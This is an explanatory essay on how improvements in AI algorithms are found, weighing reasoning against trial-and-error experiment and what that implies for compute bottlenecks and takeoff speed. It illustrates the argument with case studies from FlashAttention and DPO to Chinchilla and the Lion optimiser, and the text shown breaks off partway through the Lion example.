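# Reasoning or experiment: how algorithmic progress in AI is made, and what it means for takeoff speed

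## Two ways of finding a better algorithm

Algorithmic progress is improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from better software rather than more hardware. Software here includes a model's design, training procedure and training data. One example is the move in language modelling from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time, to the transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another at once. Other examples are better filtering of training text and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, prefers the term "software progress" in a 2026 essay because much of the gain may come from better data.

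Researchers disagree about whether people find such improvements mostly by working out in advance what should help or by trying many things and keeping the few that work. The answer affects forecasts of how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the research themselves, and of whether the supply of chips or the supply of thinking would limit that speed.

### Measuring an improvement

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by how much compute it saves. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips carry out, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under a regularity called a scaling law, a model's performance rises along a fairly smooth curve as its developer uses more compute to train it. Better software lets the developer reach the same performance with less compute, and the factor saved is the compute multiplier. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek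 and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. With a 2x multiplier, a $5 million model solves the same 40%. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x.

Effective compute is physical training compute times all the multipliers found so far. A developer who has enough chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and has found one 2x multiplier and two of 1.2x, has an effective compute of 2.88 × 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the three gains do not overlap. The resulting model is as good as one trained with nearly three times the chips under the old methods. Efficiency gains may be slightly more useful than this comparison suggests, because connecting more chips adds overhead. *Compute Multipliers*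 (2023), a practitioner's blog post, points out that a cluster with 20% more chips might calculate only 18% faster, whereas a 20% gain in efficiency has no such loss. Companies rarely use these gains to spend less. According to Amodei, they train a smarter model for the same money.

The arithmetic is a simplification, because some multipliers grow as developers train with more compute. Describing one of these as "a 2x multiplier" is incomplete without the size of model it applies to. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly cut the cost of matching an existing model. But as Epoch AI notes, it does not let the developer of the largest model get beyond what that model can already do. A multiplier measured on distilled models therefore overstates what the leading developers have gained.

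### Three uses of the same chips

An AI company's research division uses chips for several purposes, and arguments about the future of AI research often go wrong by not distinguishing them. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before and between final runs. Engineers often call the tests that prepare for a particular final run "derisking runs", as Epoch AI mentions in its breakdown of OpenAI's spending. A growing amount of compute also runs AI systems that do research themselves, writing code and monitoring experiments.

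Training compute and experiment compute contribute to progress in different ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models performance as a function of training compute times the multiplier. The multiplier's growth depends on experiment compute and on the multiplier's current level. A company that doubled its training compute but ran no experiments would get a better model this year, but its multiplier would not increase for next year.

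Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

Compute for AI researchers was a small expense until recently. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August 2026, at customer prices. In November Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day, and Emberson reported the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This money buys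 cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that go into research, whether people or AI systems do them.

The claim that "AI research needs compute" can mean at least three things: that it needs compute to run experiments, to run AI researchers, or to train new models. A company with a fixed stock of chips can move some of them from experiments to running AI researchers, which gives it more reasoning but fewer experiments. If it finds a way to run its existing models with less compute, it can also run more AI researchers per chip, but that doesn't directly reduce the compute needed to train a new model.

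### From idea to training run

OpenAI describes its research as a chain of tasks that starts with designing an improvement, continues with writing the evaluations and infrastructure to test it, and ends with building the winning ideas into a core training run. It notes that a failure at any point can hold up the whole chain. Five steps are enough to compare reasoning with experiment: having the idea, judging that it is worth testing, implementing it, testing it on a small scale, and testing it at scale.

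Suppose a researcher notices that a language model is bad at sums and suspects the cause is its training text, which contains many web pages with garbled tables. The researcher thinks of filtering those pages out. Coming up with this idea takes no new compute, but the researcher could only notice the weakness because somebody had already trained and tested the model.

Next, somebody has to decide whether to test the filter, because the laboratory has more ideas than chips to try them on. Skill at making this choice is called research taste. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, divides decisions that call for taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely than other work, partly because people disagree about them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people there still judge which ideas and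 results to pursue.

Someone then writes the filter, runs it over the whole collection of text and looks for bugs. This implementation step is mostly labour, but it matters more than it may seem to, because an uncaught bug will make a good idea look bad.

For the small test, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in whether their data went through the filter, then compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. Both models must use the same compute. *Compute Multipliers* stresses that a record score shows little, because almost any method can reach one with enough compute. It adds that most ideas fail once researchers hold compute fixed. The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be real improvements. A careful researcher repeats the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

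If the result looks good, the laboratory tests the filter in a much larger run before using it for its main model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls experiments close in size to the largest training runs "near-frontier", and gives the example of one that uses 1% of a laboratory's compute.

Researchers need large tests because small ones can make an idea look better or worse than it is. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small models and disappoint in large ones, and Epoch AI cites his remark as a reason why research may need so much compute. Small tests can also make useful ideas look bad. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that one class of known advances made smaller language models worse, but that the harm faded as the models grew, until performance was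 about level with the baseline. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, and became important in its much larger successors. This second kind of error is harder to correct, because an idea that fails a small test may never get a large one, whereas a large run will expose a false success, though only after using a lot of compute.

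Coming up with an idea, judging it and coding it mainly require cognitive labour, while testing it mainly requires experiment compute. The division is not strict, because good thinking makes a test smaller or shows when to stop it early, and most new ideas start from the results of old tests.

### What the researcher knew before the first test

The two ways of finding a better algorithm can be distinguished by what researchers knew before the first test. In deliberate reasoning, they work out from theory, known results or a diagnosis of what is going wrong that a particular change should help, then test it to check their reasoning. In trial and error, they test many candidates whose results they could not have predicted and keep those that work. Nearly every improvement involves an experiment at some point, so the presence of one doesn't show which method was used. The published explanation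 doesn't show this either, because the researchers may have thought of it afterwards.

Most real cases mix reasoning and experiment. In the invented example, the researcher reasoned from a diagnosis to the filter. But nobody could deduce how garbled a table must be before the page should be removed, so the team tried twenty thresholds and kept the best. Reasoning may also rest on experiments that someone else has already run. A researcher who uses a scaling law to predict how a larger model will behave is reasoning, but the law came from a long series of training runs.

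For this reason, counting how many famous discoveries were reasoned out and how many were found by chance would settle less than it seems to. It is more useful to ask how much progress would be lost if either experiments or good judgement became scarce.

A made-up example shows how the two scarcities differ. A laboratory has 100 ideas, six of which would work, each as a 1.2x multiplier. If it has enough compute to test them all, it finds all six and ends the year with a threefold gain (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0). If it can run only fifty tests and its researchers cannot tell good ideas from bad ones beforehand, they will typically find three, for a gain of about 1.7x. If they can rank the ideas well enough to get five of the six into the top half, they gain about 2.5x and lose rather little. If the laboratory instead has 1,000 ideas of the same average quality but still only fifty tests, researchers who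 cannot rank the ideas still find about three that work, while researchers who can rank them test the best fifty and may find far more than six.

Extra ideas therefore add almost nothing to a laboratory's progress unless it has judgement, in which case they help a great deal. The example assumes that all tests use the same amount of compute, which they do not. Economists would ask about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, meaning how readily more of one can make up for less of the other.

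### Why takeoff speed depends on it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates this idea into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves. The fastest is AI writing better AI software, where the main delay is the time needed to train a new leading model, about three months. Better chip designs take many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to bring the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of chips, and building more chip factories takes years.

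A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from the software loop alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. It could happen more suddenly than any other kind of intelligence explosion. Whether it can happen at all depends partly on the returns to software research, meaning whether each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency.

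Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* measures it by how many years of ordinary AI progress fit into a single year. Ordinary progress includes gains from new chips, but the paper's simulations hold compute constant, so "three years of progress in one year" there means six years' worth of software progress.

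Suppose that AI systems multiply a company's supply of research thinking a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same. If improvements come mainly from deliberate reasoning, the extra thinking leads to better ideas, better choices among them and smaller, more informative experiments, and progress can speed up a great deal before reaching a limit. If improvements come mainly from trial and error, the larger workforce has to wait for the same chips. This is the compute bottleneck. A sceptic imagined by Forethought argues that machine learning is empirical and experiments take compute, so past a certain point it makes no difference how many AI systems are coding them up. The sceptic adds that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed budget of experiments would yield less progress over time. Progress would still speed up for a while as the AI researchers made existing experiments more efficient,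 but after that takeoff could go little faster than the production of new chips allowed.

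## The argument over how far thinking can go without experiments

Forethought's sceptic claims that nobody can know what works without running the experiment. People debated this claim about science as a whole before they applied it to machine learning. Most of the main texts date from 2008 to 2013, when no AI system could do research, so the participants reasoned from physics, biology and economic history.

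### Experiments take time

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. Thinkism is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that the answers to hard questions are not in existing records. For example, nobody could learn how cells age by reading all of biology and thinking about it. The missing knowledge has to come from new experiments, which can go no faster than the processes they study, such as a cell's metabolism. A fast computer simulation of a cell doesn't remove this limit, because somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

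Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, but he rejects the idea that discovery could be instant. For medicine, his point about slow experiments is hard to dispute. His claim that existing data are not enough is weaker, because he doesn't estimate how much information they contain. He quotes believers in a sudden takeoff who imagine an AI cracking protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape by learning from a public archive of known structures. It got far more out of the archive than people had, but it relied on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring.

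### How much an observation can teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people use only a tiny part of the information they already have. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars start to flicker, one change per second, which adds up to about four million bits after a month and a half. Scientists realise that the bits form a picture. After years of work they are left with two kinds of theory, that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture starts arriving, and its first 128 bits, about two minutes' worth, rule out the automaton theories. By the fifth picture the scientists can predict almost everything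 they see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data far less efficiently than is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He agrees that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but he thinks that limit is very far off. One bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can eliminate on average at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty ideal yes-or-no observations could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones.

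In the invented laboratory, where six of 100 ideas work, the same arithmetic shows that testing an idea with a 6% chance of success yields only about a third of a bit of information on average, because the researchers already expect it to fail. A test whose outcome they consider a toss-up yields a full bit. Better reasoning can therefore increase how much a laboratory learns from each run, if it leads researchers to questions whose answers are in doubt.

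A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the apple passage is wrong, or at least misleading. Newton's law fits a falling apple as well as general relativity does and takes far fewer symbols to write down, so a reasoner who prefers simple theories has little reason to favour Einstein's. The evidence for choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's came from other observations, such as the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he claims only that the superintelligence would be considering the hypothesis. But researchers run experiments largely to find out which of their hypotheses is true. In Yudkowsky's own story, a planet full of geniuses thinks for ten years and cannot choose between two theories until two minutes of new data show which is right.

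Another limit is that learning more from fewer observations takes computation, which matters more for machine learning than for physics. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all after each observation. To show what it could achieve, he asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power. In medicine the extra computation is usually worthwhile, because it is cheap compared with a clinical trial. But in machine learning the experiments are themselves computation, so a researcher who thinks for longer to avoid an experiment may use more compute than the experiment would have.

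### Which fields wait for their instruments

By 2013 Yudkowsky had accepted much of Kelly's argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he writes that particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescopes, so doubling the astronomers' thinking speed would only make them more frustrated. Mathematicians are limited mostly by their own thinking. For the fields in between, he offers a rough test. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its staff can sleep, its staff must limit the research more than its equipment does. Most laboratories do close, so he infers that most research is limited by thinking rather than by equipment.

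AI companies run their chips overnight, so by this test machine learning looks more like astronomy than mathematics. The test is crude because any owner of expensive equipment wants to keep it busy, and a week-long training run continues overnight whether or not anyone is awake. Researchers may also be using many of those hours for badly chosen experiments, in which case better thinking would still help.

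Yudkowsky adds that an AI held up by slow instruments would work on building faster ones. He concedes that this takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that the delay might keep growth from becoming explosive. But he expects the delay to look short from outside, because a superintelligence would start with modern equipment and enormous amounts of data. He suggests that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow soon afterwards. AlphaFold has since largely solved protein structure prediction, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed, although Yudkowsky had in mind a far more capable system.

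Yudkowsky draws partly on evolution to argue that thinking can replace trials. Natural selection has no foresight, and by one estimate he cites, it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. Engineers needed far fewer attempts to build vehicles that outrun a cheetah. This shows that reasoning saves many trials compared with blind search, but not that an AI would save nearly as many compared with human researchers, who already reason and already skip nearly all the bad designs.

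In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei treats the question as one of degree. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, with the example that an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task over a particular period. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, the rules and habits of human societies, and the laws of physics. Some of these limits loosen with time. For instance, clever biologists might invent a test in cell cultures that replaces a slow study in animals.

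On this analysis, returns to intelligence are high even in biology, the strongest example for Kelly's argument. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He points out that a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many could also have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

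Both signs are harder to read in machine learning. A researcher who has had one success gets more chips, and so more chances at another. An idea that looks overdue may not have worked on earlier hardware. Amodei expects less from AI that improves AI than from AI in biology. In a footnote he writes that such self-improvement will probably happen, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. He does not estimate how soon those limits will take hold.

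### A few large insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky on different grounds. The two debated whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, first in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Much of their disagreement was about the size of the discoveries still to be made.

Yudkowsky expected large insights. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on until they can handle nearly every sum they meet, without ever acquiring addition in general. A person who understands addition needs none of these special cases, and someone who understood thinking as generally might improve an AI in a few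 large steps.

Hanson replies in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the few broad improvements usually need many small ones to support them. Veteran AI researchers told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also says that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. As Scott Alexander describes Hanson's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), each invention gives people a starting point for the next, from gears to the steam engine to the railway.

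Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the human brain, which differs only slightly from a chimpanzee's in evolutionary terms, yet let humans dominate chimpanzees completely. Hanson attributes this to culture. On his account, the human advantage itself came from accumulating small discoveries, which people could pass on once they had language.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Deep learning took off after researchers ran neural networks, a decades-old idea, on powerful graphics chips, and compute has been central to progress ever since, much as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson also saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world, and it lost out to fairly simple general designs that learn from data. The transformer, which researchers soon applied to images and speech as well as text, is close to what Yudkowsky meant by an insight.

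A researcher can reason out a 1.2x gain or stumble on a 10x one, so the size of a discovery does not show how people made it. But progress takes more testing when it comes from small gains. About thirteen gains of 1.2x match one tenfold gain, and if 6% of tests succeed, a laboratory would have to run more than 200 to find thirteen. Compute is therefore likely to be a tighter bottleneck if Hanson is right about the future of AI research than if Yudkowsky is.

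### Experiments that run on chips

Kelly's point about simulations largely fails for machine learning, because a neural network in a test run is a real neural network, whereas a simulated cell may behave differently from a real one. Researchers don't have to grow cultures or recruit patients, so the limits are compute and running time. A laboratory with more chips can run more tests at once. Researchers can also repeat a run with one setting changed and almost everything else the same.

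Some of the waiting Kelly described remains in AI research. Each update to a network starts from the result of the previous one, so adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Results from small networks still need to be checked in large ones, much as results from mice need to be checked in patients. New chips also take time to manufacture.

Convenient experiments let machine-learning researchers make progress without much theory, and some of them came to see this as a failing. At NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award in December 2017 for an influential older paper. In his acceptance talk, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, since alchemists developed metallurgy, dyes and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He did not want health care to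 be run by methods that nobody understood.

One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers and makes training faster. The standard explanation was that it stopped each layer's inputs from drifting as the earlier layers changed. Nearly everyone used the method, but few had checked the explanation. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that people had built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. In his view, demanding theory first had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years.

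Rahimi wanted simple experiments that would explain why a method worked, not fewer experiments, and researchers have since run some. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2018) added drift back in after the normalisation step, and the networks still trained about as well. They concluded that the method helps mainly by smoothing the training problem, so that each small adjustment has a more predictable effect. Batch normalisation had worked for years even though the accepted explanation for it was wrong.

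Theory has also begun to make some experiments unnecessary. In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically how training settings should change as a network gets wider. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% of the compute needed to train the larger model once. They used the theory to transfer good settings, but still had to find them by trial on the small model.

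LeCun's examples suggest that theory tends to come late, but they don't show that it has to. Researchers may lack a theory of neural networks because the networks are inherently hard to predict. They may also lack one because they could get results without it, or because the mathematics is too hard for people. Much better reasoners would make little difference in the first case but a large difference in the other two.

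### Thinkers in place of chips

In his note on compute bottlenecks for Forethought, Tom Davidson gives an example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, of thinking replacing compute entirely. Training a neural network is all arithmetic, so given an infinite supply of AI researchers, some of them could do that arithmetic in their heads, and the laboratory would need no chips for its experiments. Davidson calls this a toy example that is obviously not feasible in practice. He uses it against economic models in which a fixed stock of compute puts a hard ceiling on progress, however much thinking is available. Since thinking could in principle replace compute completely, such a model must fail somewhere.

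That point is a long way off. Suppose a modest experiment takes 10²¹ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation every ten seconds without sleeping, they would finish in about 40,000 years. AI systems doing research have the further problem that they run on chips themselves. A language model with 100 billion parameters carries out roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). If it needed five tokens to work through a multiplication, it would use about a trillion operations on a calculation the chip could do directly in one.

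Davidson's example therefore shows that substitution is possible in principle, but it is almost no guide to what a thousand times as many AI researchers could do with today's chips. To save compute, they would need shortcuts that predict the result of a training run without doing all its arithmetic, as astronomers predict an eclipse without tracking every atom of the Moon. Some systems have no good shortcut, such as Amodei's example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where even an enormous increase in computing power lets people forecast only slightly further ahead. Training runs are partly predictable. Scaling laws let researchers forecast fairly well how a familiar design will improve as it grows, but the effect of a new design often surprises the people who thought of it.

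## How well-known improvements were found

The original papers on ten well-known techniques, published between 2015 and 2025, give some idea of how well researchers can predict what will work. Most describe what the researchers knew before they ran any experiments, and some mention how many versions they tried. The techniques range from ones that people worked out almost entirely on paper to one that a computer found by trying tens of thousands of programs.

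### Worked out on paper

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates the words of a passage to one another. For a passage of N tokens, it fills an N × N table of scores, so a passage twice as long needs a table four times as large. By 2022, many researchers had tried to speed this up by approximating the table. Their methods used fewer operations, but many ran no faster.

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued that attention was slow mainly because of the time spent moving data. A graphics chip has a large memory and a tiny one next to its processors that is roughly ten times faster. The standard program wrote the whole table of attention scores to the slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory, and later recalculates some values instead of storing them. Both techniques were already well established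 in computing.

Mathematics alone could show that this would help. Standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to Nd + N², where d is the number of values that represent each token, typically 64 to 128. FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the fast memory. Because d² is many times smaller than M, FlashAttention moves much less data. On a GPT-2 model, it did more arithmetic than standard attention (75 billion operations against 67 billion), but it moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, still attributes the gain to memory traffic.

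FlashAttention gives mathematically the same output as standard attention, so nobody had to train a large model to check whether it reduced quality. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the FlashAttention paper's experiments used about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but much of that went to training models to demonstrate its benefits. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that nine needed a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these, like FlashAttention, were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although testing them could still take many chips for a short time.

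Theory also came first in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues' work on carrying training settings from a small model to a large one. It starts from the statistical fact that the sum of n independent random numbers centred on zero typically grows in proportion to √n, so dividing the sum by √n keeps its size steady. Each layer of a neural network adds up many such terms. An earlier paper in the series had shown that with the usual settings, some values inside a network blow up after a single training step as the network gets wider, while others change by the same amount at any width. A learning rate low enough to control the exploding values would leave the others almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore derived a separate scaling rule for each type of layer.

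In one of their tests, the best learning rate for an ordinary network shifted about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192, but under the new rules it stayed the same. The theory justified transfer only across width. The team found by experiment that most settings also carry over to deeper networks and longer training, though the spread of the network's random starting values transfers poorly across depth. They also searched for the best settings by experiment, trying 256 combinations on the small version of one language model. The method is so useful because the best settings stop changing at a width where the model's performance is still far from its best, which the team couldn't explain and called a theoretical puzzle.

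Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came from a few lines of algebra. Developers make chatbots more helpful partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these preferences to train a second model that gives each answer a numerical reward. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that get a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do without the second model.

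They took a known formula for the ideal result of the older procedure and rearranged it to give the reward for an answer y:

reward(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the ideal chatbot gives answer y, p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. But Z is the same for all answers to one question, and the standard statistical model of preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z cancels out. This leaves a simple training rule, which is to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, each compared with the starting model.

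The algebra shows that DPO and the older procedure have the same ideal chatbot as their goal, provided that people's choices fit the statistical model, but it took experiments to find out whether training would get there. On models with up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. DPO gives more weight to the pairs of answers that the model ranks wrongly, which follows from the derivation. The team also tried a cruder rule that weighted every pair equally, and found that it could make a model's output degenerate.

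### From a puzzle or an idea to a design

By 2015, researchers in image recognition knew that networks with more layers tended to do better, but only up to a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, examined what happened beyond that point. The deeper networks did worse on their training images as well as on new ones, so the problem wasn't that they had memorised the training images. A 56-layer network can always match a 20-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, so training was failing to find a solution that existed.

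He and colleagues made that solution easy to find. They added shortcuts that carry a block's input x around its layers and add it to their output F(x), so that the block produces F(x) + x. The layers now only have to output zero for the block to pass its input along unchanged. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error from 27.9% to 28.5% without shortcuts but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% with them. The shortcuts added no parameters.

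The team never found out why ordinary deep networks train so badly. When they measured the training signal, they saw no sign that it faded as it passed back through many layers, which was the usual explanation. They guessed that very deep networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later work. Experiments also helped to settle the form of the shortcut. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same group tried scaling it, gating it and randomly switching it off in a 110-layer network, and none of these worked better than passing the input through unchanged. Another team had developed gated shortcuts at about the same time, so anyone working on very deep networks could probably have come up with the idea.

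The inventors of the transformer also had a good argument before they tested it. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs process a passage one word at a time, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle. Information from the first word has to pass through every step in between to reach the last. Attention can link any two words in one step, and other researchers were already adding it to recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed removing the recurrence and keeping the attention. They calculated that this would also take less arithmetic, as long as a sentence had fewer words than the number of values representing each word. That was usually true in translation, the task they were working on.

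This was a reason to try dropping recurrence, but it left most of the design open. The paper reports eighteen variations on the basic model. Some changed the number of attention calculations, or "heads", that the transformer runs side by side. With one head, it scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and with 32 it also scored below the best. The team represented word order with a pattern of sine waves because they expected it to make relative positions easy to learn, but letting the model learn its own representation worked almost exactly as well.

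According to a footnote on contributions, Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", so the published eighteen are probably a small selection. The experiments used little compute by later standards. The larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, and Barnett estimates that all the published runs together used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The prediction that the transformer would train faster was clearly right. The paper's other argument, that shorter paths between words make long-range relationships easier to learn, is harder to judge because none of the published experiments isolates it.

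### Measured, or simply tried

Some questions have a numerical answer that nobody knows how to derive, such as how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from a series of training runs that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years, the leading laboratories mostly trained larger and larger models on about the same amount of text.

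Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the trade-off again at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. In the simplest, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest error. They also fitted a formula to all their results:

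error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that can only be found by measurement. All three analyses found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also worked out where the earlier study had gone wrong. A developer normally lowers the learning rate gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length and estimated the results of shorter training from partway through, when the learning rate was still too high. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the fit. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than those in the later study. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter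 model Gopher should have been a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much text. To test this, they trained one such model, Chinchilla, with the same compute, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

In this case a set of experiments produced the mistake and a larger set corrected it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that the correction took so long because the experiments were expensive and the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the corrected rule of about twenty tokens per parameter is best only if the developer wants the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

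SwiGLU is a change to the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately between attention steps. With SwiGLU, the layer calculates two sets of values and multiplies them together, so that one set acts as gates that turn the other up or down. Gates had already worked well in LSTMs and other networks, which was a reason to try them, but there was no theory of which kind would work best. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared eight versions of the layer with equal parameters and compute. All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones at predicting missing text, and SwiGLU and the closely related GEGLU did best. At the speed the paper gives, each full training run took about 22 hours on a small cluster of Google's chips.

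Shazeer, who had also helped invent the transformer, offered no explanation and attributed the result to "divine benevolence". The result held up in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compared many proposed changes to the transformer and found that both gated layers again beat the original. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still called the reasons for the layers' success poorly understood, and analyzed how the gates affect training.

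Lion is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of training examples. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found it by having a computer search through short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They also tested more than two million random programs on a small task, but the best was still clearly worse than AdamW, the standard human-designed optimiser.

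The team therefore started from AdamW and let programs evolve. The computer kept a population of 1,000 programs, repeatedly copied a good one with a random change, and discarded the oldest. It scored a program by using it to train a tiny model, which took up to twenty minutes on one chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most were duplicates, so the computer ran only 20,000 to 30,000. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

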